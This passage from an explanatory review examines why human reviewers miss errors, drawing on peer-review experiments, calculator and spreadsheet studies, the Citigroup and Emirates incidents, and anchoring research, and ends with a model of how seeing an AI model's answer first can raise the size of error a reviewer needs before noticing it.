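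Later trials of brief interventions are not much more encouraging. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined two trials in which journals emailed reviewers to remind them to check the items on a reporting checklist. Across 421 manuscripts, the reminders raised the share of items adequately reported by only two percentage points, and the true effect may have been zero. The trials measured the quality of the manuscripts rather than what reviewers noticed, so reviewers could have spotted omissions that authors did not correct.

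### Errors that reviewers notice but do not report

A reviewer who stops early will appear to have missed the remaining errors. In a letter to Times Higher Education, the medical researcher Trisha Greenhalgh described unknowingly taking part in an earlier *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors. Richard Smith, the journal's former editor, had written that none of the 300 reviewers found more than five of them. Greenhalgh had told the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listed three of its fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller review. A researcher counting errors would have recorded that she found three out of eight, even though those three were enough for an editor to reject the paper.

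Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may also have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper, so the true detection rates in such studies could be higher than the published ones. But this can't explain the low scores of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection. They had not decided that the paper should be rejected, so they had reason to keep looking, and they still found fewer errors than the reviewers who had.

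Journal reviewers also overlook missing information. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019) examined whether reviewers of 120 clinical trial reports noticed when a report described something inadequately, such as how patients were randomised. The journals' usual reviewers identified 19.0% of the inadequate items but also criticised about 20% of the adequate ones, so a reviewer's criticism did not indicate whether the reporting was inadequate.

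The usual reviewers did better on some items, catching 34% of inadequate descriptions of how the randomisation sequence was produced and 28% of those of outcomes. Both items are central to whether a trial can be believed. Once again, the items reviewers missed most were not the more important ones.

In the same study, early-career researchers checked the reports with an online tool that took them through the required items. They identified 83.6% of the inadequate items, but also criticised about 37% of the adequate ones. A greater readiness to object may explain part of the improvement, but not all of it, because they criticised inadequate items more often than adequate ones. As in the security experiment, people found much more when they were told exactly what to look for. The comparison is not entirely fair to the usual reviewers, who had the whole paper to judge and may have considered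 incomplete reporting minor.

### A welcome result hides errors

An error can also be harder to find because the paper around it is attractive. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes how Emerson and colleagues tested this with two versions of a made-up clinical trial. One version reported a positive result and the other found no difference between the treatments, but they were otherwise the same, including the planted errors. Reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each received one version, and 210 returned a review.

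Reviewers of the positive version found an average of 0.41 errors, and reviewers of the no-difference version found 0.85, even though both versions contained the same errors. Reviewers also scored the methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 compared with 7.53), although its wording was identical. Of the reviewers who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publishing it, compared with 80.0% for the no-difference version.

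The difference in errors has two possible explanations. Reviewers who liked the result may have read the paper less critically and missed errors, or they may have noticed just as many but not thought them worth mentioning in a paper they wanted to see published. Reviewers who found the no-difference version dull would have had a motive to list reasons for rejecting it. The higher score for identical methods slightly favours the first explanation, because it suggests that the result affected how reviewers judged the work and not only what they wrote down. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but an error goes uncorrected whether a reviewer misses it or sees it and doesn't report it.

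Expectations about a paper's quality may have a similar effect. Some reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial discovered that the test papers were based on published articles. Schroter and colleagues report that some of these reviewers assumed they must be good, while others realised that someone had deliberately damaged the papers and looked harder for errors. This evidence is anecdotal because nobody assigned the reviewers to one belief or the other. But it fits the result of Emerson and colleagues, and it resembles the case of the readers who overlooked the word "survivors" when it suited the story of an air crash.

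A positive result can make reviewers miss minor errors as well as major ones, and the trial gives no evidence that the effect is stronger for major errors. The effect matters more for major errors because they have worse consequences and because they can themselves produce the positive result. For example, an analysis that wrongly shows a drug to be effective gives reviewers a positive finding, which makes them less likely to object.

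### Flaws in how the parts fit together

The results in Baxt and colleagues' manuscript did not support its conclusions. This was the manuscript's most important error, and arguably a whole-output error, but 68% of the reviewers did not notice it.

Reviewers in this study found the mismatch between results and conclusions about as often as the average major error (32% compared with about 34%), and more often than the average minor one. The 68% figure therefore doesn't show, as it is often taken to, that reviewers miss the point of a paper while correcting its details. It is still a bad result, since checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion is close to the main purpose of peer review.

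Some evidence from programming suggests that errors are harder to find when they are spread out. Spadini and colleagues describe experiments by Baum and colleagues on delocalised defects, which a reviewer can see only by combining information from different places in the code. Reviewers with a larger working memory (the ability to keep several things in mind at once) were more effective at finding these defects. This may be because a reviewer has to remember one part of the program while reading another, but the result is a correlation, and people with a better working memory may differ in other ways too. Baum and colleagues also varied the order in which reviewers saw the parts of a code change, but found no substantial evidence that this made the review easier or better.

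Errors in a paper's starting assumptions may be even harder to catch, because the evidence against them can lie outside the paper. Schroter and colleagues singled out errors about a study's context as ones that editors should not rely on reviewers to detect. Arthur's *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ* reached a similar conclusion from the reviews of 12 articles. The reviewers were good at finding *study errors*, which can be found by examining the design and statistics, but showed much less awareness of *mental model errors*, which are mistaken beliefs about the subject that the study takes for granted.

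Arthur's study is small and preliminary, and it did not use planted errors. Whether a field's basic beliefs are mistaken is also more open to dispute than whether a trial was badly randomised, so some reviewers may have considered the assumptions and found them sound. Still, the distinction helps explain how experts can do well on serious errors in one study and badly in another. Every trained reviewer knows the rule that biased randomisation breaks, but a false assumption that the reviewer shares with the paper's writers breaks no such rule, and expertise may even make it seem more natural.

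## Are bigger numerical errors easier to notice?

Bigger numerical errors are usually easier to notice, but mainly for people who already have some idea of the right answer. The effect of an error's size is easier to test with numbers than with flaws in papers or programs, because an experimenter can enlarge a numerical error without changing anything else. In the closest thing to such a test, most people still missed one answer that was more than twice the correct value.

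### A calculator that gives wrong answers

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave university students maths problems and an on-screen calculator that displayed false answers to some of the problems. The students thought they were helping to test a tutoring program. In one problem, they had to work out how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994, which is 52. In another, a student had paid $6,766 for 12 credit hours (the units American universities use to measure courses), and they had to work out the price of each hour, which is $563.83. Half the students saw these word problems, and the rest saw the same sums as bare numbers, such as "What is 1,994 minus 1,942?"

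In the first study, 120 students used a calculator altered to add 15% to the answers to these two problems, so it displayed 60 years and $648. Another 120 used a working calculator. LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious of an answer if they typed the whole sum again, or if they saw the false answer but entered the right one. Of the 120 students with the altered calculator, 21% were suspicious on the age problem and 7% on the tuition problem. Only four of them mentioned suspicion in their final feedback. Students with the working calculator almost never retyped a sum, so the measure reflects reactions to the errors rather than a general habit of double-checking.

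LaCour and colleagues then tried larger errors. In pilot studies with 61 people in total, adding 30%, 60% or 90% made little difference, and only adding 120% made people much more likely to be suspicious. They therefore used 120% in the second study, with 120 students at a different university. The calculator now gave the grandmother's age as 114 and the price of a credit hour as about $1,240. They also added two problems in which the false answer broke a basic rule of arithmetic. The third study repeated the second with 122 students, except that the best performers could win a $5 gift card.

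| Problem | Right answer | Displayed answer | Suspicious users, no prize | Suspicious users, with prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, 15% added | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) | Not tested |
| Tuition, 15% added | $563.83 | $648 | 8 of 109 (7%) | Not tested |
| Age, 120% added | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| Tuition, 120% added | $563.83 | About $1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
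| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

Users were suspicious more often when the error was larger, but the problem itself mattered at least as much. A tuition answer that was 120% too high made 15% of users suspicious, while an age that was only 15% too high made 21% suspicious. In the second study, about three quarters of users showed no suspicion when half of 0.9 was given as 3.45, nearly eight times the right answer, even though half of 0.9 has to be less than one.

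Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain these results. Students who could win a prize scored higher on the study's other maths questions than students in the first two studies, so they probably did try harder. But they were not significantly more suspicious of the calculator than students in the second study. In the first study, LaCour and colleagues also made some students wait four seconds for each answer, hoping they would estimate it themselves in the meantime. The wait had no effect either.

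The percentages leave out students who did a sum without the calculator, some of whom might have recognised a false answer at once. A student who had doubts but entered the false answer anyway is also counted as not having suspected anything. The true share who noticed an error could therefore be somewhat higher.

### Why 114 years looks wrong and $1,240 does not

People can catch a wrong answer by deliberately checking it, for example by estimating the result first, but LaCour and colleagues cite research showing that students almost never do this. Someone who isn't checking notices a wrong answer only if it is strange enough, and LaCour and colleagues call this point the *passive threshold*. In all three studies, students who did better on the other maths questions were more likely to become suspicious, which suggests that knowing more maths makes a wrong answer more likely to cross the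 threshold.

An age of 114 is easy to recognize as wrong because everyone knows roughly how long people live. Few people know roughly what a credit hour costs. To see that $1,240 is wrong, a student has to multiply it by 12 and compare the result, almost $15,000, with the $6,766 in the question. LaCour and colleagues attribute the gap between the two problems to difficulty, since 1994 minus 1942 is much easier to work out mentally than 6,766 divided by 12. Everyday knowledge and difficulty probably both contributed.

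The effect of the wording suggests that everyday knowledge helps people notice errors. Students given word problems were much more suspicious than students given bare numbers when the calculator added 120%, but no more suspicious when it added 15%. When LaCour and colleagues analysed the three studies together, they found that the larger error significantly increased suspicion only among students with word problems. This is probably because a grandmother of 60 is at least as believable as one of 52, so the story gave students no reason to doubt the answer with the smaller error. The answer conflicted with the story only when the grandmother was 114. In the air crash puzzle, by contrast, the story made the wrong word seem natural.

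The evidence on wording is stronger than the evidence on size. LaCour and colleagues randomly assigned the wordings within each study, although only two of the problems with false answers came in both wordings. The students who saw the smaller errors, however, attended a different university from those who saw the larger ones. The estimate for the bare-number problems was also imprecise, so a larger error may have helped a little on those problems too.

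Few people know what a year of care for 2,000 patients should cost, so for most reviewers the clinic note's £2,400,000 is more like the price of a credit hour than the grandmother's age. Dividing that by 2,000 gives £1,200 per patient for three visits, which more people might recognise as too high.

### Sums that people already know

Error size has a more consistent effect when people judge simple arithmetic. In these experiments, participants see an equation such as 6 × 4 = 22 and press a key to say whether it is true. The *split* is the difference between the displayed answer and the right one. Ashcraft and Battaglia reported in 1978 that people reject false equations faster when the split is large, and later researchers have repeatedly found the same *split effect*.

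In *Dissociation between arithmetic relatedness and distance effects is modulated by task properties* (2014), participants took 583 milliseconds to reject a number far from the right product and 606 milliseconds to reject a closer one. They were also more accurate with the distant numbers, at 97%. The usual explanation is that people already have a rough answer in mind. Someone who knows that 6 × 4 is in the twenties can reject 58 immediately, but has to remember or work out the exact product to reject 22. The rough answer gives them an independent expectation, and recalling it takes no effort after years of practice, but nobody has memorised the answer to a calculation like 6,766 divided by 12.

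Larger errors seem to be easier to notice only up to a point. *Brain-mechanistic responses to varying difficulty levels of approximate solutions to arithmetic problems* (2016) compared small, medium and large splits. People responded 196 milliseconds faster to medium splits than to small ones, but only another 36 milliseconds faster to large ones. Accuracy improved from small to medium splits, then stayed almost the same. Once an answer falls outside the range people expect, making the error larger does little to make it easier to notice. If this also applies to reviewers, a hundredfold error may be barely easier to notice than a tenfold one.

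A smaller error can be easier to notice than a larger one if it breaks a familiar rule. *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems* (2024) describes studies in which people rejected 6 × 4 = 23 faster than 6 × 4 = 22. 23 is closer to the correct answer, 24, but it is odd, and multiplying by an even number always gives an even result.

Participants in these experiments only judged short sums that they knew might be false, and the differences in their response times were fractions of a second. The split effect helps explain how a large error can stand out, but it does not show how often a reviewer would catch one in a long document.

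### Errors in spreadsheets

Checking a spreadsheet is closer to the work reviewers do. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that participants in nine inspection experiments, more than 1,000 people in total, found an average of 60% of the errors. These experiments usually group errors by type rather than by how much they change the result. *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection* (Teo and Lee-Partridge, 2001) reports that detection depended on the type of error, how prominent it was and practice.

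Two experiments with nearly the same spreadsheet had opposite results for the most trivial errors. Howe and Simkin tested 228 students in 2006. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, adapted the spreadsheet and gave it to 34 accounting and finance students and 13 professionals, mostly accountants. The adapted spreadsheet contained clerical errors (such as misspellings), breaches of company rules (such as overtime pay for someone not entitled to it), data entry errors (such as numbers stored as text), and faulty formulas.

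| Type of error | Howe and Simkin's students | Bishop and McDaid's students | Bishop and McDaid's professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 66% | 11% | 17% |
| Rule violation | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Data entry | 72% | 63% | 68% |
| Formula | 54% | 63% | 79% |

Howe and Simkin's students found more of the clerical errors than of the faulty formulas, as the common claim would predict. But Bishop and McDaid's professionals corrected 79% of the faulty formulas and only 17% of the clerical errors. The likely reason is that Howe and Simkin had told their students that the spreadsheet might contain spelling errors. Bishop and McDaid had not, and most of their professionals thought such errors irrelevant. The two experiments also used different participants, and the second counted only errors that people corrected, but neither difference easily explains why students found 66% of the clerical errors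 in the first experiment and corrected only 11% in the second. As in the code review experiments, people found more of what they thought they were supposed to look for.

The professionals did much worse on one tenfold error. A formula compared the company's office expenses with a limit of 7,000, although a note on the spreadsheet gave the limit as 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at the formula exactly twice, and those who corrected it spent an average of 14 seconds on the first look. None corrected it on the second. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula's logic so easily that they didn't examine the number. The cell showed only the words "Exceeds Limit" or "Within Limit", so no figure of the wrong size appeared on the sheet. With only 13 professionals, the gap between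 them and the students could be due to chance.

In another formula, some reviewers fixed one error but left a larger one. The formula was meant to copy a yearly cost from another sheet, but it referred to the wrong cell and multiplied the value by four, even though the right cell already held a yearly figure. Of the professionals, 38% corrected the formula completely, and another 46% noticed a problem but did not fix it properly. About two thirds of that second group corrected the cell reference but missed the multiplication, which would leave the cost four times too high. They may have stopped looking once they had found something to correct.

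Many errors may have survived because nobody looked at the cells that contained them. Bishop and McDaid recorded which cells people selected and for how long, and found that people who inspected more cells corrected more errors. The number of cells inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in the number of errors corrected. This is a correlation, and more skilful or motivated people may have both inspected more cells and corrected more errors.

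### Omitted items and wrong plans

Whether an omission in a spreadsheet is hard to find depends on what is missing. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reproduces results from Anderson, who planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and asked 65 experienced users to find them. They found 37% on average. The error they found most often, 58% of the time, was a formula that left out a variable. They found a typing error in the data 32% of the time and a number stored as text 15% of the time.

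This seems to contradict Panko, who writes that detection rates for omissions tend to be very low, especially when the person who built the spreadsheet misunderstood the situation. But Anderson's missing variable was probably still visible elsewhere on the sheet, so an inspector could see that the formula should have used it. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes a company with ten important costs whose spreadsheet has rows for only nine. Everything that remains may look correct, as in the psychology papers from which Litvak deleted information, even if the missing cost is the largest and the total is far too low.

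Aurigemma and Panko also tested errors that people had made naturally. Business students had earlier built spreadsheets from a written description of a company, and other students each inspected one of them. Inspectors found 69% of the *execution errors*, in which the builder had the right plan but typed it wrongly, and 48% of the *planning errors*, in which the plan itself was wrong. The 69% is a rough figure because only 16 of the 97 errors were execution errors. Aurigemma and Panko's explanation is that a typing slip often makes a cell look odd, while a wrong plan may not. Neither type of error is necessarily larger than the other.

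More reviewers can help with the harder errors. In Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 students found 63% of eight planted errors when working alone. Groups of three found 83%, and the gain was greatest for the types of error that individuals found hardest. But the groups found no new errors when they met, and only pooled those their members had already found.

People often check a spreadsheet by looking it over to see whether the results seem reasonable. Panko found no evidence for the common belief that this catches at least the most serious errors, and he cites two studies suggesting that people are poor at recognising even those. One difficulty is that a wrong total, unlike a crash, isn't obviously a fault, and the spreadsheet often contains the only existing calculation of its result. Software testers call this lack of a second source the *oracle problem*,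 where an oracle is any independent way of knowing the right output.

### A bank transfer and a take-off weight

In two well-documented workplace cases, enormous errors passed several checks. Both are known because the checks failed, and nobody has counted the similar errors that employees caught in time, so they can't be used to estimate a detection rate. But they do show what a check needs to compare to work.

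In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, about 290 billion times the correct amount. According to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, which cited the Financial Times, a payments employee and a second worker missed the error, and the bank processed the transaction the next day. A third employee discovered the error an hour and a half later. No money left the bank, and Lake (2025) quotes Citigroup as saying there was no impact on the bank or its client.

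*Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) reports that the second worker's task was to check the transaction. The obvious check was to compare the amount with the $280 that the bank meant to credit, but it is unclear whether either of the first two employees did so. Quartz reports that the third employee instead noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. A large error is hard to miss when checking balances, because $81 trillion would throw them off even if the transaction looked ordinary on its own.

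In the second case, in March 2009, an Emirates aircraft with 275 people on board struck its tail on the runway at Melbourne and ran off the end before getting into the air. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011) traced the accident to a single digit. The first officer typed a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes into a laptop instead of the intended 362.9, so the laptop calculated a take-off speed and an engine setting that were too low for the real weight.

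The first officer copied the wrong weight and the results onto the flight plan. The procedures then gave the crew several chances to find the error:

| Check | What the crew compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken check of the weight | The weight in the aircraft's flight computer with the weight in the laptop | The crew omitted it, probably because of distractions |
| Check of the take-off settings | Figures from the laptop with copies of the same figures on the flight plan | They agreed |
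| Reading out the weight | 361.9 tonnes in the flight computer with the weight on the flight plan | The first officer misread the plan as 326.9, then "corrected" it to 362.9 |
| Check for gross errors | A speed of 265 knots from the flight computer with 225 knots from the laptop | The captain accepted the figure |

The second check could not have found the error, because both sets of figures came from the same wrong calculation. The third check put the right and wrong weights side by side, but the first officer thought he had miscopied the figure. He corrected the flight plan and left the laptop's results unchanged. This is close to what the common claim describes, since he fixed what looked like a small error and missed the large one behind it.

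The last check compared two values for a speed that depends mainly on the aircraft's weight. They should have been within two knots of each other but were 40 apart. The ATSB suggests that the captain may have missed the difference because both numbers ended in a five. The crew were not rushed, since the aircraft left the terminal seven minutes early, but other people were talking and working in and around the cockpit.

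The 100-tonne error made the weight only about 28% too low. The ATSB found that the crew's normal flights varied so much in weight and take-off speed that the wrong values did not look unusual. A French study reached a similar conclusion about pilots more generally. Such errors had caused at least one serious event a year over the previous two decades. The worst, at Halifax in Canada in 2004, killed all seven crew members of a cargo aircraft. Nothing in the cockpit showed the Melbourne crew how quickly the aircraft should be accelerating, so they could only compare the feel of the take-off with earlier ones, which had also varied widely.

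## How does seeing an answer first make large errors harder to notice?

Larger numerical errors stand out mainly to people who already have some idea of the right answer. If a reviewer reads the output first, their own estimate may be anchored to it, which can make an error of any size harder to notice. Anchoring alone doesn't explain why a reviewer would catch a small error and miss a large one, because the larger error still leaves a larger gap between the output and the reviewer's estimate.

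### One quantity, two questions

To demonstrate anchoring, psychologists usually ask people to compare an unknown quantity with a given number, the *anchor*, and then to estimate the quantity. For example, they might ask one group whether the tallest redwood is taller or shorter than 20 metres, ask another group the same about 168 metres, and then ask everyone how tall it is. People who considered 168 metres usually give higher estimates. In some experiments the anchor comes from a wheel of fortune or the last digits of a person's Social Security number, so it carries no information about the quantity.

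An AI model's answer is a serious attempt at the question, so a reviewer has good reason to take it into account. One experiment in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this situation by showing 368 people an "example answer" before each question, supposedly from another participant. The participants' own estimates were about two thirds of a standard deviation higher after high examples than after low ones.

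In another of the experiments, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers. Each question came with a hint that the river was shorter than a high anchor (twice its true length) or longer than a low one (half its true length), so participants knew that the anchor was wrong and in which direction. Their estimates still averaged 1,567 km more with the high anchors, although the two sets of rivers were about equally long.

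### Why estimates move towards the anchor

According to the *insufficient adjustment* account, people start at the anchor and move away from it in steps until they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose a reviewer of the clinic note thinks anything from £200,000 to £600,000 is plausible. This reviewer would start from the note's £2,400,000 and stop at £600,000, the near edge of the range. Someone with the same range who started from a very low figure would stop at £200,000.

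If this account is right, people in a hurry should stop even closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 898 participants, and published their plans in advance. Time pressure did not significantly strengthen anchoring in any of them, and the combined correlation was only 0.02. They conclude that people do not move steadily away from the anchor, but they still favour a version of the account in which people move back and forth.

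The test is less decisive than one would expect from the number of participants, because two of the experiments produced no ordinary anchoring that time pressure could strengthen. When people clicked on a line to show the distance between two cities, higher anchors led to lower estimates. When 60 people chose between two possible counts of a letter in a grid, the anchors had no clear effect. Röseler and colleagues acknowledge that in the other two experiments, people under time pressure may have adjusted faster instead of stopping earlier.

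The choice experiment found no anchoring effect, which matters here because reviewers often accept or reject an output without writing down their own estimate. Anchoring may be weaker in that kind of decision than in the standard experiment. But the choice experiment had only 60 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich argued that people adjust from starting points they come up with themselves and know to be slightly wrong, such as 0°C for the freezing point of vodka, but not from uncertain numbers that someone else supplies. On that view, adjustment could not explain how an AI model's answer influences a reviewer's judgment. Röseler and colleagues report that researchers have since dropped this distinction.

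Röseler and colleagues consider the *selective accessibility* account of anchoring falsified, partly because other researchers failed to replicate one of its key results. The account says that people who consider whether an anchor could be right look for reasons why it might be, then remember those reasons when they make their own estimate. This would explain a reviewer's mistake, since someone who reads £2,400,000 might think of specialist staff and expensive equipment, which make a large sum seem reasonable.

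Frederick and Mochon proposed instead that an anchor changes how large other numbers seem, an idea known as *scale distortion*. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons illustrate this with the weight of a giraffe in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*. A guess of 1,000 pounds may seem reasonable, but it can seem far too heavy to someone who has just been thinking about 15 pounds. £240,000 might look too low beside £2,400,000, even if the reviewer's beliefs about the health service have not changed. But *Anchoring without scale distortion* reports that anchors still influenced estimates after people had answered twelve questions about other values on the same scale. By then, people should have been comparing their estimates with the newer numbers, so scale distortion can't easily explain this result.

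Lewis and colleagues add that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme. In one experiment, 1,165 people predicted the total score in basketball games after seeing an expert's prediction, and the last digit of each person's phone number determined how far their prediction could be from the expert's. Of the people who could move by at most six points, 44% moved the full six, while 57% of those who could move by up to 15 points moved by six or more. A reviewer with the same reluctance might cut £2,400,000 to £1,500,000 and leave most of the error in place. This reluctance would better explain why reviewers correct an error too little than why they fail to notice it.

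None of these explanations fits all the results, so the effect is better established than its cause. Warning people about anchoring may not help much. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists a failed attempt to confirm that a warning changes how far people adjust from anchors they generate themselves.

### Impossible anchors

An anchor can influence people even when they know it is impossible. Mussweiler and Strack (2001) asked people about Gandhi's age when he died. *A meta-cognitive account for the impact of implausible suggestions on estimations* (Egidi and Hasson, 2009) recounts that people gave higher estimates after being asked whether he died at 214 than after being asked about 86. However, an anchor of 271 led to about the same estimates as 214.

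Mussweiler and Strack propose that people given an impossible age for Gandhi first adjust it to the highest age they think anyone can reach, then consider whether he might have lived nearly that long. Every impossible age leads them to the same limit, so raising the anchor further doesn't increase its effect on their estimates. A more absurd figure should therefore be easier to reject.

Egidi and Hasson found no such ceiling when they asked about less familiar quantities, such as the top speed of a particular sports car. To choose the anchors, they asked 40 students for the highest possible value in each category, for example the speed of the fastest car. They set the lower anchor one standard deviation above the average answer and the higher anchor four standard deviations above it. In all three experiments, the higher anchors led to higher estimates.

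In the second experiment, estimates averaged 0.93 standard deviations above the supposed maximum with the lower anchors and 2.45 with the higher ones. Raising the anchor by three standard deviations therefore raised the estimates by about 1.5. In the third experiment, the estimates rose by a little over a third as much as the anchors. Estimates kept rising with the anchor even in a range that other students had thought impossible.

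In the first experiment, participants could agree or disagree with statements such as one that the Pontiac Solstice can reach 226 miles per hour, and 26% of the responses agreed with the anchor. When participants disagreed, their estimates did not depend on whether the statement began with "It is true that" or "It is false that".

In the first two experiments, raising the anchor had a larger effect on topics where people had little confidence that they knew the maximum, such as deaths in natural disasters or sections in a Sunday newspaper, than on topics where they were more confident (cars, films and skyscrapers). There were only three topics of each kind, so other differences between them may have contributed. Knowledge, which Egidi and Hasson measured by how closely people's estimates agreed, made little difference to the anchor's effect. Their results therefore support a link between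 anchoring and low confidence more clearly than one between anchoring and ignorance.

Low confidence might also explain why they found no ceiling. Even on the subjects people felt surer about, students' confidence in the maximum averaged only 2.58 out of 7. Most people are probably much more certain that nobody lives to 214. Reviewers of the clinic note probably have no such firm limit in mind for the cost of a health service.

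### Estimating before or after seeing an adviser's figure

Reviewers often read an answer and then ask themselves what they would have expected. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another’s Hypothesis*, ran three experiments with 359 students to test whether people can do this. The students estimated the years of 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building, and saw another student's estimate of each. One group made their own estimate before seeing the other student's estimate, and a second group made it afterwards.

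Both groups then judged how likely it was that the right year lay within a range around the adviser's estimate, such as 1910 to 1930 for an estimate of 1920. By this point both groups had seen the same information, so a purely logical judge would have given the same answer in either order.

| Experiment | Median distance from adviser, estimated first | Median distance from adviser, saw adviser first | Probability given to adviser's range, estimated first | Probability given to adviser's range, saw adviser first |
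|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 10 years | 48.1% | 53.1% |
| 2 | 51 years | 10 years | 50.9% | 54.3% |
| 3 | 55 years | 20 years | 48.8% | 54.4% |

The smaller distances in the first two experiments could mean only that people sensibly used the adviser's estimate. The third experiment separated this deliberate use from unwanted influence. Koehler and Beauregard told students who had already seen the adviser's figure to write down the guess they would have made without it, and let them make a second estimate that took it into account. Even the first guesses were much closer to the adviser's figure than those of students who had answered independently.

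Students who saw the adviser's figure first were also more confident that the adviser was right. Koehler and Beauregard call this an *illusion of confirmation*. The adviser's figure pulls people's own estimates towards it, and they then treat the agreement as evidence that the figure is correct. An AI model's answer could similarly shape the expectation a reviewer checks it against.

The increase in confidence was only three to six percentage points, and both groups were already far too confident. The range contained the right year only 18.5% of the time in the first experiment and 15% in the other two. In the third experiment, the difference in confidence disappeared once Koehler and Beauregard accounted for how close each student's own guess was to the adviser's. This fits their explanation, but the evidence is a correlation because nobody independently varied how close the guesses were.

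Being aware of the influence did not prevent the illusion. In the second experiment, some students rated how much the adviser had influenced each guess before they judged the adviser's accuracy. Their most common rating was 10 out of 10, but rating the influence did not significantly change their estimates or their confidence. Koehler and Beauregard also cite work by Wilson and colleagues in which neither warnings nor rewards for accuracy eliminated anchoring.

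Seeing an answer first doesn't always draw people towards it. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies in which people who saw advice before forming an opinion adjusted away from it. They gave fewer estimates close to the advice than people who formed an opinion first and then revised it. This "push-away" effect depended on how confident people were in the advice. A reviewer who starts out sceptical might therefore become too ready to object.

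### Distant advice loses weight

A person who has already made an estimate can tell how far an adviser's figure is from it. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, studied how this distance affects people's willingness to change their minds. Participants, who could earn money for accuracy, estimated the dates of historical events. They then saw the same questions again with their own estimate and another student's, and gave a final answer.

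Yaniv calculated the *weight of advice* by dividing how far a person moved towards the adviser's estimate by the original distance between the two estimates. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they accepted it completely. In the first study, the average weight was 0.27. Suppose a person first dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and the adviser says 1830. At that weight, the person would move 20 of the 75 years and answer 1885.

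More knowledgeable people gave advice less weight. Yaniv suggests that people can recall the evidence for their own opinion but can't see the evidence behind the adviser's, so those who know more have more evidence to weigh against the advice. People also gave advice less weight the further it was from their first estimate.

Yaniv describes someone who thinks two places are about 10 miles apart. If an adviser says 15 miles, the person may simply revise the estimate upwards. If the adviser says 80, the person has to consider that "either his or my estimate must be mistaken". A reviewer needs to have the same thought about a gross error, which depends on having their own estimate in mind, like the 10 miles here.

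*Why Do People Give Less Weight to Advice the Further It Is* shows mathematically that a rational person may discount advice that is far from their own answer when they know more about their own competence than about the adviser's, because the distance can suggest that the adviser isn't competent. A reviewer who is already certain that an AI model is reliable would have less reason to draw this conclusion.

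*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) corrected part of this account with six experiments. People gave less weight to advice that was far from their own estimate, as Yaniv had found, but also to advice that was very close, because they then often kept their original answer. Very distant advice still influenced people. They moved a smaller share of the way towards it, but the total amount they moved kept increasing with distance.

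Schultze and colleagues also found that advice close to people's own estimates made them more confident in their final answers. The added confidence is reasonable if the two estimates are independent. But in Koehler and Beauregard's experiments, the adviser's figure had caused some of the agreement that made people more confident.

### How large an error can anchoring hide?

A simple model shows what anchoring can and can't explain. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from an experiment. Suppose a reviewer who had not seen the output would estimate *m*, and the output gives a larger value, *y*. Seeing the output pulls the reviewer's estimate towards it by a weight *w*, between 0 (no pull) and 1 (complete acceptance). The anchored estimate is then

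*wy* + (1 − *w*)*m*.

The reviewer compares the output with this anchored estimate and flags it if the gap is larger than a tolerance, *t*. The gap is

*y* − [*wy* + (1 − *w*)*m*] = (1 − *w*)(*y* − *m*),

so the reviewer flags the output only if *y* − *m* is greater than *t* / (1 − *w*). The table shows the result for an estimate of 100 and a tolerance of 50.

| Pull of the output (*w*) | Reviewer flags outputs above | Anchored estimate at that point | Gap |
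|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 350 | 300 | 50 |

If the correct answer is 100 and the AI outputs 300, a reviewer who first made an independent estimate of 100 would flag the error of 200. A reviewer who saw the output first, and gave it a weight of 0.8 and their own estimate 0.2, would arrive at 260 and accept 300 because the gap is only 40.

But anchoring only increases how large an error must be before a reviewer notices it. If the reviewer gives the output any fixed weight below 1, a larger error always leaves a larger gap between the output and the reviewer's estimate, so a reviewer who flags an output of 400 would also flag one of 4,000. Larger errors would be harder to notice than smaller ones only if the anchored estimate rose faster than the output. The evidence suggests that it rises more slowly at large distances. People give advice less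 weight when it is far from their own estimate, the estimates of Gandhi's age stopped rising, and Egidi and Hasson's participants moved by only a third to a half as much as the anchors.

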